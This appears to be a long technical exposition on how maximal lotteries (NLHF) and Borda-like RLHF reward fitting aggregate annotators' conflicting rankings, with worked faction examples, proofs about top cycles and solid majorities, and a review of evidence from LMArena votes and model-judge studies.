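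The compromise failed in the earlier 60/40 example because a majority preferred option a. Here, when a faction prefers its own favourite to m, the other two factions outvote it.

Moving m down one place reverses the result. Suppose the favourites form the original cycle and every faction ranks m third of four:

- Faction A ranks the responses a, b, m, c.
- Faction B ranks them b, c, m, a.
- Faction C ranks them c, a, m, b.

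Now A and C prefer a to m, A and B prefer b to m, and B and C prefer c to m. Response m loses every contest, and *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* notes that maximal lotteries never select such a response. At 45/35/20, a, b and c keep their probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30.

The cases in between also have a simple pattern. Keep the same cycle and let each faction place m either second or third:

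| Factions that rank m third | Probability of m at 45/35/20 | Effect on the other responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | a, b and c all get zero |
| Only A | 0.30 | m replaces c |
| Only B | 0.60 | m replaces a |
| Only C | 0.10 | m replaces b |
| Two or three | 0 | a, b and c are unchanged |

When one faction ranks m third, m takes all the probability of the response that this faction ranks last. Suppose only B ranks m third. Then A's ranking is a, m, b, c, B's is b, c, m, a, and C's is c, m, a, b. All three rank m and a next to each other. Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries treat two such responses as variants of one option. The pair gets the probability that a would have without m, and a separate vote between the two decides how to divide it. Factions B and C prefer m to a, so m wins by 55 to 45 and takes the full 0.60.

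When two factions rank m third, the original lottery still beats m, by an expected margin of 0.18 if only A ranks m second, 0.06 if only B does, and 0.03 if only C does. A lottery that gave m any probability would therefore lose on average to the original, so it couldn't be maximal.

A faction that ranks m third can lose a lot or nothing by doing so, depending on whose favourite m replaces. If only B ranks m third, m replaces A's favourite in the lottery and b keeps its probability of 0.10. If B instead ranks m second, m gets all the probability, so b loses its 0.10.

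## Which responses can receive positive probability in general

A real prompt has far more than three or four possible responses, and annotators rarely divide into two or three factions. Some limits on which responses a maximal lottery can include hold for any number of responses and any mix of rankings. Most of these limits follow from the fact that every response with positive probability ties exactly with the lottery.

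A maximal lottery p gives probability zero to any response that loses to it on average. By definition, p's expected margin against each response is non-negative. The average of these margins, weighted by each response's probability in p, is the margin of p against itself, which is zero. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number with positive weight is zero, so every response with positive probability must tie with p on average.

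### One response or at least three

Assume that no two responses tie, which is certain if the number of annotators is odd and their rankings are strict. By the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the lottery then puts all its probability on one response only if there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise at least three responses share the probability. Two can't share it because one of them beats the other, so a model that always gave the stronger response would draw when the lottery picked that response and win when it picked the weaker one. The lottery would therefore lose to that model on average.

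Because of the exact draw, a minority's favourite can be part of a mixture only if its wins and losses against the lottery cancel. It must therefore beat at least one other response in the support and lose to at least one. If a faction with 20% of the annotators ranks b first, annotators outside the faction who make up more than 30% of the total must also prefer b to some other response in the support.

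Beating a response that has zero probability in the lottery doesn't help, so b gains nothing from beating c in the earlier example with 900 annotators.

### The top cycle

The top cycle generalizes the Condorcet winner to cases where none exists. It is the smallest set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set. It contains only the Condorcet winner if there is one, and all three responses in the equal-thirds cycle. Liu and colleagues call it the Condorcet winning set and prove that, without ties, the support always lies inside it. Their algorithm finds the set in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of responses.

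A maximal lottery puts no probability outside the top cycle, T. To prove this, let t be a maximal lottery for a vote restricted to the responses in T, and suppose another lottery p puts some probability outside T. The part of p inside T can at best draw against t. The part outside loses to t, because every response in T beats every response outside it. So p loses to t on average and can't be maximal.

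Being in the top cycle doesn't guarantee a response any probability. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, here relabelled a, b, c and m. They specify only the pairwise results, but three equal factions with these rankings produce them:

- Faction A ranks the responses a, b, m, c.
- Faction B ranks them b, c, m, a.
- Faction C ranks them c, m, a, b.

Two thirds of the annotators prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, two thirds prefer c to m, and two thirds prefer m to a. These majorities connect all four responses in one cycle, so all four are in the top cycle. The only maximal lottery nevertheless gives 1/3 each to a, b and c, and zero to m. Against m, the lottery's expected margin is

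1/3·(−1/3) + 1/3·(1/3) + 1/3·(1/3) = 1/9,

where the terms are for a, b and c. Response m beats a but loses to b and c, so it loses to the lottery on average.

With an odd number of annotators and strict rankings, the number of responses with positive probability is always odd, so it can be one, three or five, but not four. Under these conditions, the vote margin between any two responses is odd. Each response with positive probability must tie exactly with the lottery, which gives one equation per response. If the number of these responses were even, the determinant of the equations would be odd and therefore nonzero. The only solution would then set every probability to zero, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to one.

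Which response gets zero probability depends on the sizes of the majorities as well as their directions. A group of 16 annotators can produce six majorities in the same directions as in the example, but with m beating a by 3/8 and every other margin equal to 1/8. The lottery then gives 0.2 to a, 0.6 to b and 0.2 to m, so m rises from zero and c falls from 1/3 to zero. Kreweras's version of the rule, which ignores the sizes of majorities, would still give m zero probability.

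The top cycle can contain a response that every annotator ranks below the same alternative, which *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) describes as the top cycle's main disadvantage. In the example with three equal factions, suppose faction A moves m to the bottom of its ranking. Every annotator now prefers c to m, but m still beats a, so it stays in the top cycle. A maximal lottery never gives such a response positive probability. If it did, moving m's probability to c would produce a lottery that beats the original, since c does at least as well as m against every response and also beats m.

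A four-response example from Liu and colleagues shows that NLHF may not preserve preferences for every response, even when the top cycle contains them all. They nevertheless suggest that it could, because if the majorities are random, the top cycle almost always contains every response as the number of responses grows.

### Solid majorities

We can often rule out responses without working out the top cycle. If a solid majority with a share σ of the annotators prefers every response in a set S to every response outside it, each response in S beats each one outside by a margin of at least 2σ − 1. The proof for the top cycle used only such wins, so it also shows that no response outside S gets positive probability.

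The solid majority doesn't have to agree on how to rank the responses within S. For a prompt about a worrying symptom, suppose 55% of annotators prefer any response that advises seeing a doctor to any response that doesn't. They may disagree completely about which of the responses with that advice is best, but the lottery still gives zero probability to every response without it, even one that the other 45% all rank first.

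A response can also get zero probability without a solid majority against it, as the favourites of the left and right factions did in the earlier example on a political spectrum. The solid-majority test therefore identifies some, but not all, of the minority favourites that get zero probability.

Because the majority can disagree within S, a lottery can mix several responses and still leave out a large minority's favourite. Suppose 60% of the annotators rank b last and are divided in a cycle over three other responses, while the remaining 40% rank b first:

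| Share of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20% | a1, a2, a3, b |
| 20% | a2, a3, a1, b |
| 20% | a3, a1, a2, b |
| 40% | b, then a1, a2 and a3 in every possible order equally often |

Two of the three majority groups and half of the minority prefer a1 to a2, so a1 beats a2 by 60 to 40. By the same margin, a2 beats a3, a3 beats a1, and each of the three beats b. There is no Condorcet winner, and the lottery gives probability 1/3 to each of a1, a2 and a3. It gives b probability 0, although b has twice as many first-place rankings as any other response. Random dictatorship would return b 40% of the time.

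This is a problem for how Liu and colleagues interpret their theorem. They treat a mixed output as one that preserves minority preferences, and conclude that NLHF can preserve them without an extra term in the training objective. The theorem gives a correct condition for when the lottery mixes, but that condition doesn't determine whose responses are in the mixture.

Their interpretation is right in a weaker sense. In the example, only 40% of annotators prefer a1 to a3, yet the model answers a1 a third of the time. Whenever the lottery mixes and there are no ties, each response in it loses to some other response in it, so the minority that prefers the losing response sometimes gets it. But people who call for preserving minority views usually mean groups like the 40% who favour b, and that group never sees its favourite. Evidence that Condorcet winners are rare would show that mixing is common,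 but not that such groups are represented.

As with the divided majority earlier, the 40% can still decide which of the other three responses wins. If they all ranked those three in the order a1, a2, a3, the lottery would always pick a1, but no ranking they submit can give b positive probability.

### Testing a particular response

For a finite list of responses with known margins, a linear program determines whether b can receive positive probability. It maximizes p(b) over probabilities p(y) that are non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy p·M ≥ 0. If the maximum is zero, no maximal lottery includes b.

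*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* uses the term "bipartisan set" for the set of responses that have positive probability in at least one maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt call this the essential set. There is usually only one maximal lottery, and the program then returns b's probability in it. If there are several, adding one annotator with any strict ranking leaves exactly one, as Brandl and Brandt point out.

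Given a maximal lottery, we can check by hand whether a response b can receive positive probability by computing the lottery's expected margin against b. If the margin is positive, b cannot. In the 60/40 example with a1, a2 and a3, the margin is 0.2, so b is excluded. If the margin is zero and the lottery is the only maximal one, b is in its support. With several maximal lotteries, a zero margin does not guarantee this. For example, when two factions of equal size disagree about a and b, always answering a is maximal and has zero margin against b, but gives b zero probability.

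These tests apply to the exact lottery, which a trained model will only approximate. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) proves that, for any small tolerance ε, some lottery over on the order of 1/ε² responses loses by at most ε on average to any alternative. The number of responses needed doesn't grow with the length of the list, so a nearly maximal lottery may omit most of the responses in the exact lottery's support.

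Responses with small probabilities are the easiest for an approximate solution to omit. In the earlier cycle with factions of 49%, 26% and 25%, the exact lottery gives 0.50 to a, 0.02 to b and 0.48 to c. An even split between a and c never returns b, but its expected margin against any response is at least −0.01, which means losing at most 50.5% of comparisons. A training procedure accurate to within one percentage point of margin could therefore leave out b, the favourite of 26% of the annotators.

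An approximate lottery can also include responses that the exact one excludes. If a solid majority with share σ prefers everything in S to everything outside it, a lottery that puts probability q outside S loses to the best lottery on S by an expected margin of at least q(2σ − 1). With a tolerance of ε, q can therefore be at most ε/(2σ − 1). If ε is 0.01, the excluded responses can have a total probability of up to 5% when the solid majority is 60%, and up to 50% when it is 51%. A minority's favourite may therefore appear in a trained model because of a small training error.

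### When the list of responses changes

The results so far depend on which responses are on the list. If someone adds a response and the existing lottery has a positive expected margin against it, the lottery remains maximal and the new response gets zero probability. If the margin is negative, the lottery is no longer maximal, and the new response must get some probability. Deleting a response that has zero probability leaves the lottery maximal, because its expected margins against the remaining responses don't change. These facts are part of a property called agenda consistency, which *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) lists among the advantages of maximal lotteries for comparing AI agents.

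That paper also states that the rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition best known from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The condition requires the comparison between two given lotteries to depend only on the margins between the responses in them. This is consistent with the counterexample to regularity by Ghasemi and colleagues, in which adding c raises b's probability from 0 to 1/3 although a still beats b. Adding c leaves every comparison among the old lotteries unchanged, but the old winner, "always answer a", no longer wins because c beats a.

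If 60% of annotators prefer response a to response b and these are the only two responses, b gets zero probability. Adding a response c can give b positive probability only if a majority prefers c to a and a majority prefers b to c. The 40% who prefer b to a can supply most of the votes for both if they rank the responses b, c, a. The remaining votes must come from two separate groups within the 60%, each containing more than 10% of all annotators. One group must rank c above a, and the other must rank b above c.

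Suppose a third of the majority ranks the responses c, a, b and the other two thirds rank them a, b, c. The shares are then 40% for a, b, c, 40% for b, c, a and 20% for c, a, b. Response a still beats b by 60 to 40, but b beats c by 80 to 20 and c beats a by 60 to 40. By the formula for a three-faction cycle, a gets 0.6 and b and c get 0.2 each. Adding c raises b's probability from zero to 0.2 because the majority that prefers a to b disagrees about where to rank c.

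Removing a response from this list can have an even larger effect. Without c, b's probability returns to zero. Without a, b beats c and gets probability 1. Whoever chooses which responses annotators compare can therefore change b's probability from 0 to 1, even if no annotator's preferences change.

A less obvious change to the list is adding copies of existing responses. Adding exact copies of b can't give b or its copies positive probability if a solid majority ranks them all below its own set. Near-duplicates are a bigger concern. Halpern and colleagues note that one substantive answer may appear in many versions that differ in phrasing, order or length, and that the number of versions partly depends on how developers sampled and filtered the responses.

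As with m and a earlier, adding a reworded version of an answer leaves the other answers' probabilities unchanged if every annotator ranks the two versions next to each other. Those probabilities can change if some annotators rank a third response between the two versions. In the cycle with factions of 45%, 35% and 20%, a gets 0.60, b gets 0.10 and c gets 0.30. Suppose we add a′, a reworded version of a, and annotators making up 6 of faction B's 35 percentage points like the new wording enough to rank the responses b, a′, c, a. Everyone else ranks a and a′ next to each other, with half preferring each.

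Response a′ beats b by 65 to 35, just as a does. It also beats a by 53 to 47 and c by 51 to 49, whereas a loses to c by 45 to 55. That makes a′ a Condorcet winner, so it gets probability 1. The favourites of factions B and C both fall to probability zero because 6% of the annotators preferred one wording of a rival answer.

Halpern and colleagues are right that no degree of similarity rules this out in every case. But the more similar the copy, the narrower the original majority must be for the copy to reverse it. In this example, c led a by 10 percentage points, and 6% of annotators were enough to overturn that lead. They would not have been enough if c had led by 30 points. When the original list has only one maximal lottery, a sufficiently close copy changes the other responses' probabilities very little. But if a minority's favourite depends on a narrow majority, each extra version of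 a rival answer is another chance for that majority to flip.

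## How often annotators' preferences leave no Condorcet winner

A minority's favourite can share the probability with other responses only if the prompt has no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that Condorcet winners become vanishingly rare when a few annotators independently rank a very long list of responses. Their proof depends heavily on there being few annotators and no factions. The available measurements provide little evidence of how often real annotators leave a single prompt without a Condorcet winner.

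### Random rankings of a long list

The theorem assumes that annotators draw their rankings from a Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c, an annotator ranks them a, b, c with probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, and c, b, a with probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. All annotators have the same weights and draw independently. If the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, an assumption known as impartial culture.

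Suppose m annotators rank n responses, where m is at least three and the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest stays below a fixed bound as the list grows. The chance of a Condorcet winner then shrinks like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m rounded up. With three annotators the exponent is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so making the list 100 times as long makes a winner about a tenth as likely. With five it is 1 − 5/3 = −2/3, so a list 1,000 times as long makes a winner about a hundredth as likely.

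A rough count explains the rate. With three annotators, a response is the Condorcet winner if no two of them rank the same rival above it. Suppose the response is in the top fraction u of all three rankings. The probability that two particular annotators both rank a given rival above it is at most about u², so we expect up to about n·u² such rivals among n. This number stays small only if u is around 1/√n or less. The chance that a given response ranks that high for all three annotators is about n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the chance that a Condorcet winner exists is about n^(−1/2). With five annotators, three must agree to defeat a response, so u can be as large as n^(−1/3), and the same count gives n^(−2/3).

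For three annotators and equal weights, we can also calculate the chance itself:

| Number of responses | Chance of a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

Earlier work had established the rate for an odd number of annotators under impartial culture, and Liu and colleagues extended it to unequal weights. They also simulated three to six annotators ranking 100 to 400 responses, with one response given up to about 1.65 times the weight of the others. In a million trials per setting, the chance that this response was the Condorcet winner fell at the predicted rate. The simulations drew rankings from the Luce model, so they test the formula but not whether annotators' rankings follow that model.

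With an even number of annotators, a response can fail to be a Condorcet winner merely by tying with a rival. For four annotators, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks like 1/n, but the same rough count suggests that the chance of a response that no rival beats shrinks only like n^(−1/3). Always giving an unbeaten response is a maximal lottery, so when such a response exists, the model doesn't have to randomize, even without a Condorcet winner.

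### Disagreement as noise

Under the Luce model, the share of a large population that prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. With weights of 3 and 2, 60% prefer the first. This is also the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF normally uses to turn votes into rewards. The response with the largest weight beats every other response, so the population has a Condorcet winner unless two responses tie for the largest weight. Liu and colleagues prove that RLHF and NLHF choose the same single response when preferences follow this model.

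The missing Condorcet winners in their theorem therefore come from sampling only a few annotators. Suppose one response has weight 2 and 99 others have weight 1. A sample of three annotators produces a Condorcet winner only about a quarter of the time, about as often as with equal weights. With 201 annotators, the response with weight 2 is the Condorcet winner in more than 99.9% of samples. A lottery based on three annotators would often mix several responses, but the mixture would mostly reflect which three people the developer happened to ask.

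The bound on the weights also matters. If one response has weight 100 and 99 others have weight 1, the first is the Condorcet winner at least 97% of the time, even with only three annotators. A language model can produce almost unlimited responses, but most are much worse than the best ones, so the list that matters for the theorem contains only responses of roughly comparable quality. That list may be short for a factual question and long for a request for a poem.

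Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few responses. For three responses, they divided the annotators at random among the six possible rankings, with every division equally likely, and found that about 6% of divisions (exactly 1/16) produced a cycle. The other 94% have a Condorcet winner, though Liu and colleagues call the 6% "not small". Under impartial culture with a very large number of annotators, the chance of having no winner is similar, about 9%, but only if the three responses are exactly equal in popularity. If one is more popular than the others, the chance falls to zero as annotators are added.

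A Condorcet winner almost never exists if the number of annotators is fixed and the list of responses keeps growing, but the most popular response almost always wins if the list is fixed and the number of annotators keeps growing. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when both grow together.

### Adding factions

The Luce model has no factions, because annotators' rankings are independent once the weights are known. With 100 equally weighted responses, two annotators share a first choice only 1% of the time. Members of a united faction always share one, so if the annotators form two united factions of unequal size, the larger faction's first choice is the Condorcet winner, however many responses there are.

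A corollary by Liu and colleagues partly addresses this by allowing some of the m annotators to have any preferences, including identical ones. There must be fewer than m − ⌈m/2⌉ of these annotators, and the rest must still draw independently from the Luce model. The limit is therefore zero out of three annotators, one out of five and 49 out of 101. The chance of a Condorcet winner still falls to zero as the list grows, but the guaranteed rate is slower. With one arbitrary annotator out of five, for example, the exponent changes from −2/3 to −1/3.

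But this may require an extremely long list of responses. Suppose 49 of 101 annotators rank response *a* first, and the other 52 each draw a ranking independently, with all rankings equally likely. A rival beats *a* only if at least 51 of those 52 prefer it, and the probability of that is about 1 in 85 trillion for any given rival. Even with a trillion responses, *a* is the Condorcet winner at least 98% of the time.

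A much smaller united faction, well short of a majority, can also produce a Condorcet winner. If 30 of the 101 annotators rank a first and the other 71 each rank the 100 responses uniformly at random, a is again the Condorcet winner at least 98% of the time. The minority's favourite then gets all the probability because the other annotators don't agree on an alternative. Real opponents of a would probably agree with each other more than this.

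Factions can also create cycles that persist however many annotators vote. Three united factions can do this, as in the 45/35/20 example, and so can two factions whose members agree only loosely. Suppose faction A, with 60% of annotators, draws its rankings with weights of 9 for a, 3 for a compromise m and 1 for b. Faction B, with 40%, uses weights of 144 for b, 12 for m and 1 for a. In a large population, a beats b by about 54 to 46, while b beats m and m beats a by about 52 to 48 each. The lottery selects a and b with probability of about 0.24 each, and m with probability of about 0.53.

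Response b gets a share here because the 60% majority is not united. About 31% of A's members rank something other than a first, and a quarter of them prefer m to a. Whether a real minority's preferred response would also get a share depends on how much the members of each group agree, which can't be inferred from the size of the minority or the length of the list.

### Human votes on language models

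Most of the human votes available for testing these ideas come from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose between the responses of two anonymous models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* ranked the 20 models in an early release of 33,000 conversations using several voting rules, including a version of maximal lotteries that produces a ranking. The results mostly agreed with the site's own ratings, but the lottery method found some cycles, including one among three models in the bottom half of the ranking. A cycle that low does not affect the lottery over all 20 models.

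Without ties, there is always a cycle when no Condorcet winner exists, but cycles can also occur when there is one. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the Luce model, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the list grows. A cycle prevents a reward score from reproducing every majority, but it doesn't by itself make the maximal lottery randomize.

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, pooling a set of LMArena votes across languages produced a lottery with only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, although that model did worse in some languages. Results vary more across narrower groups of prompts. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, used a release of 135,634 votes on 53 models, collected between April and July 2025. They kept the 17,480 that compared 15 selected models, then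 computed lotteries for different types of prompt.

For English prompts that involved no code, mathematics or instruction following, Gemini 2.5 Pro got all the probability. For English coding prompts without mathematics or instruction following, DeepSeek R1 got 71.4% and other models shared the rest. For English instruction-following prompts without code or mathematics, GPT-4.1 got 58.3%. These lotteries include a small penalty for concentrating the probability, but it would affect a winner only if its lead over some rival was very narrow.

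Some of the mixing could be due to chance. The 15 models form 105 pairs, so the 17,480 votes amount to about 166 per pair, and a margin below roughly 0.15 could easily be random variation. Individual groups have fewer votes. Ma and colleagues displayed groups with as few as 100, or about one per pair, as long as at least 94 of the 105 pairs appeared, and treated the missing pairs as ties. If a coin toss decided every pair, the chance that one of the 15 models would beat all the others is 15/2¹⁴, or about 0.1%, so the lottery would nearly always mix even if users had no real differences of opinion.

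LMArena's votes also can't show whether people's preferences among responses to the same prompt leave no Condorcet winner. The 17,480 votes cover 17,296 distinct prompts, so a typical prompt has one vote on one pair of responses. The options being compared are models, which give different responses to different prompts, so three models can form a cycle even if all users agree. Suppose everyone ranks the models 1, 2, 3 on coding prompts, 2, 3, 1 on poems and 3, 1, 2 on recipes, and each type makes up a third of the prompts. The pooled votes form the equal-thirds cycle, although every prompt has a response that everyone prefers. A model can also win overall even if the votes cycle on many individual prompts.

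Evidence from outside language models is also limited. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) describes large departures from a consistent order as rare in pairwise competitions. For several datasets, including one from the video game Street Fighter, it fitted models that allow cycles. In the strongest cycle in the fitted model, each competitor beat the next with a probability of at least 0.59. Otherwise, the win probabilities were largely the same as those of a model that gives each competitor a single strength score. However, these are contest results, not opinions about which option is better.

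For elections, Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard that reports a cycle in a large electorate. This shows that cycles aren't confined to small groups, but one example isn't enough to estimate how common they are.

### Cycles among substitutes for human annotators

Studies that replace people with other kinds of judge find cycles more often. Ma and colleagues evaluated ten language models on 8,742 prompts from RouterBench, a collection of tasks for comparing such models. They used three language models as judges, telling one to emphasise rigour, another depth and the third efficiency. For 500 test prompts, they assigned all three judges to all 45 pairs of models.

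Pooling the preferences within a benchmark could again produce a Condorcet winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other model on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, and GPT-5 did so on the programming tasks of LiveCodeBench. The lotteries for individual prompts within those benchmarks varied widely. Some prompts had no Condorcet winner, and for some the lottery didn't include the overall winner.

This shows that individual prompts can produce mixtures even when the pooled data have a winner, but it doesn't provide a rate for human annotators. The researchers gave the judges different priorities to imitate human disagreement. They consulted the judges only when both models had succeeded at the task and the benchmark scored them equally, which happened in about 41% of the sampled pairs. The benchmark's scores decided another 22%, and the other 37% were ties because both models had failed. Many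 prompts could therefore lack a Condorcet winner because of ties alone.

The same researchers did report a rate for a driving simulation, where about a third of the traffic configurations produced a cycle. The options were five driving programs, and the three judges were formulas that gave different weights to speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. One formula put 95% of its weight on avoiding collisions, and another put only 2% there. This rate depends mainly on the formulas the researchers chose.

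*Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. It treated six performance measures, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, as voters. For each subject, it searched all 20 sets of three measures, and many sets of three models, for a cycle, and found at least one in 51 subjects (89%). A subject counts even if only one combination of measures and models cycles, so this does not show that 89% of subjects lack a Condorcet winner.

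A single model judge can also have cyclic preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines cases in which one judge, given the same instruction, prefers model A's response to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. It tests for these cycles among models of very different strength and among models of similar strength. With only one judge, such a cycle involves no minority. If a developer uses that judge in place of human annotators, the maximal lottery will still mix the three responses, and the mixture will reflect the judge's inconsistency.

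None of these studies measures how often a minority faction's favourite response receives positive probability. Even a reliable estimate of how often there is no Condorcet winner wouldn't tell us this, because a lottery may mix only the majority's responses. A direct test would need many people to compare the same responses to the same prompt, and a record of who cast each vote so that researchers could identify the factions.

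A study of how often preferences leave no Condorcet winner would also need far more annotators per prompt than the few in Liu and colleagues' examples. In the cycle with factions of 45%, 35% and 20%, c beats a by only 55% to 45%. A random sample of 25 annotators would reverse that result about 30% of the time, and a would then usually appear to be the Condorcet winner. About 400 people would have to judge the same pair to distinguish a margin of 0.10 from a tie with reasonable confidence.

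## Borda-like averaging and the compromise nobody ranks first

RLHF scores each response by how well it does on average, so a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every rival, can still come second. When annotators split 60/40, RLHF may select a compromise that nobody ranks first, and it can also give all the probability to the favourite of the 40%.

### Why a fitted reward follows the Borda score

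Suppose that, for a given prompt, the developer knows P(y ≻ z), the fraction of annotators who prefer y to z, for every pair of responses. Each response y gets its own reward r(y), which can be any number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This probability is 1/2 when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as y's lead grows. Training picks the rewards that make the annotators' votes as likely as possible, with the compared responses drawn from some distribution D.

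Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that these rewards rank responses by Borda score. Suppose we raise r(y) slightly. The training loss then changes at a rate proportional to the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z), taken over responses z drawn from D. At the best fit this average must be zero, since otherwise a small change in r(y) would improve the fit. It follows that

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y ≻ z) = Borda(y).

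So the model predicts y's average win rate correctly, even if it gets y's win rate against each rival wrong. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over the same z. The equation then becomes Borda(y) = f(r(y)), with the same f for every response. Since f rises with t, a response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the theorem to RLHF. They call an annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the votes but isn't an input to the reward model. They also add a small penalty on large rewards, since the loss may otherwise have no minimum. For example, if every annotator prefers one response to all the others, raising its reward always improves the fit. When all pairs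 are equally common, the penalty doesn't change the order of the responses.

In practice, the theorem can fail because a reward model scores every prompt and response with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that, when rewards are linear in fixed features of the text, training can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. So although RLHF targets the Borda score, a trained model may not match it.

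### A compromise at 60/40

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need the money. This problem isn't specific to Borda scores. A maximal lottery would also leave out the grant, because with only two responses, both methods choose the one that more annotators prefer.

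The two rules can differ once the list includes a compromise. Suppose response a leaves out the grant, b is mostly about it, and m adds a short note on it. Response d is a wordier version of m that everyone likes less. Faction A, with 60% of annotators, ranks the responses a, m, d, b. Faction B, with 40%, ranks them b, m, d, a. Each entry below is the fraction of annotators who prefer the response on the left, and the total is its number of Borda points:

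| Response | over a | over m | over d | over b | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| m | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| d | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 1.2 |

Response a beats each rival by 60 to 40, so the maximal lottery always picks it. But response m has the most Borda points, so RLHF picks m if all pairs are compared equally often.

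Fitting the rewards shows how this happens. If we centre them on zero, they are about 0.54 for m, 0.32 for a, −0.32 for b and −0.54 for d. The model's predictions for m are then:

| Rival of m | Annotators who prefer m | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 55.4% |
| b | 60% | 70.1% |
| d | 100% | 74.5% |
| Sum | 200% | 200% |

The sums match, as the proof requires, but all three predictions are wrong. No single set of scores can fit all the votes. The model predicts that m beats a, although 60% of annotators prefer a, and this comparison determines what the chatbot says.

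The gap in Borda points between two responses is the average number of places by which annotators rank one above the other. Faction A ranks a one place above m, while faction B ranks m two places above a, because d comes between them. Faction A contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points to a's lead over m, and faction B contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points to m's lead over a. In effect, Borda scoring treats each B member's preference for m over a as twice as strong as each A member's preference for a over m.

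If we remove d, both gaps are one place and the larger faction wins. The points become 1.2 for a, 1.0 for m and 0.8 for b, so Borda scoring and the maximal lottery both select a. Every annotator prefers m to d, yet including d changes the Borda winner from a to m. B's ordering of its last two responses also matters. If B ranks the responses b, m, a, d, then a gets 2.2 points and m gets 2.0, so a wins even with d on the list.

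### How many inferior responses it takes

The example assumes that all responses are equally likely to serve as comparisons. Now let them come from any distribution D, and let faction A have a share α above one half. The Borda score of m minus that of a is the sum of D(z)·(P(m ≻ z) − P(a ≻ z)) over the four responses z, counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie:

- For z = a, the term is D(a)·((1 − α) − 1/2), or −(α − 1/2)·D(a).
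- For z = m, it is D(m)·(1/2 − α), or −(α − 1/2)·D(m).
- For z = d, it is D(d)·(1 − α), because everyone prefers m to d but only faction A prefers a to d.
- For z = b, it is zero, because faction A prefers both a and m to b and faction B prefers b to both.

So m outscores a exactly when

D(d)·(1 − α) > (α − 1/2)·(D(a) + D(m)).

Response m always outscores b and d here, so it wins whenever this condition holds. With a 60/40 split, d must be more than a quarter as common as a and m together. If all four responses are equally common, the condition becomes α < 2/3.

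Adding more responses like d makes the compromise harder to beat. If there are k of them and every response is equally common, m wins if α is below (k + 1)/(k + 2). Two are enough for m to beat the favourite of a 70% majority, and nine are enough against a 90% majority. Since d is only a wordy version of m, a language model could easily produce nine of them. Whether a 90% majority gets its favourite could then depend on how many versions of the compromise the developer showed annotators.

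Adding bad responses to the list doesn't generally have this effect. A response that both factions rank last adds equally to the scores of a and m, because everyone prefers both to it. Only responses that some annotators place between a and m affect which of the two scores higher, and in this example they help m because the minority places them there. Responses that A placed between a and m would help a instead.

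### Broadly acceptable or merely bland?

The two rules treat the factions as follows:

| Responses on the list | Rule | Choice | Rank for A (60%) | Rank for B (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, m, d, b | Maximal lottery | a | First | Fourth of four |
| a, m, d, b | Borda score | m | Second | Second |
| a, m, b | Either | a | First | Third of three |

Under the Borda score, each member of A gets a response one place lower in their ranking than under the maximal lottery, and each member of B gets a response two places higher. This helps the minority here by avoiding the response it likes least, but it doesn't give the minority's own view a share of the answers. Neither rule ever selects B's favourite, whereas random dictatorship would do so 40% of the time.

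Halpern and colleagues credit Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki with the classic complaint that the Borda score, by rewarding broad acceptability, favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

We can't tell from the votes whether the complaint is right about a particular response. Suppose every annotator values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, so always answering a gives an average value of 0.6. If both factions value m at 0.9, perhaps because it answers the question and includes a useful note, m is much better than a. If they value it at 0.1, perhaps because it is a vague reply only slightly better than the answer they dislike most, m is much worse. Both cases produce the same rankings and the same Borda winner.

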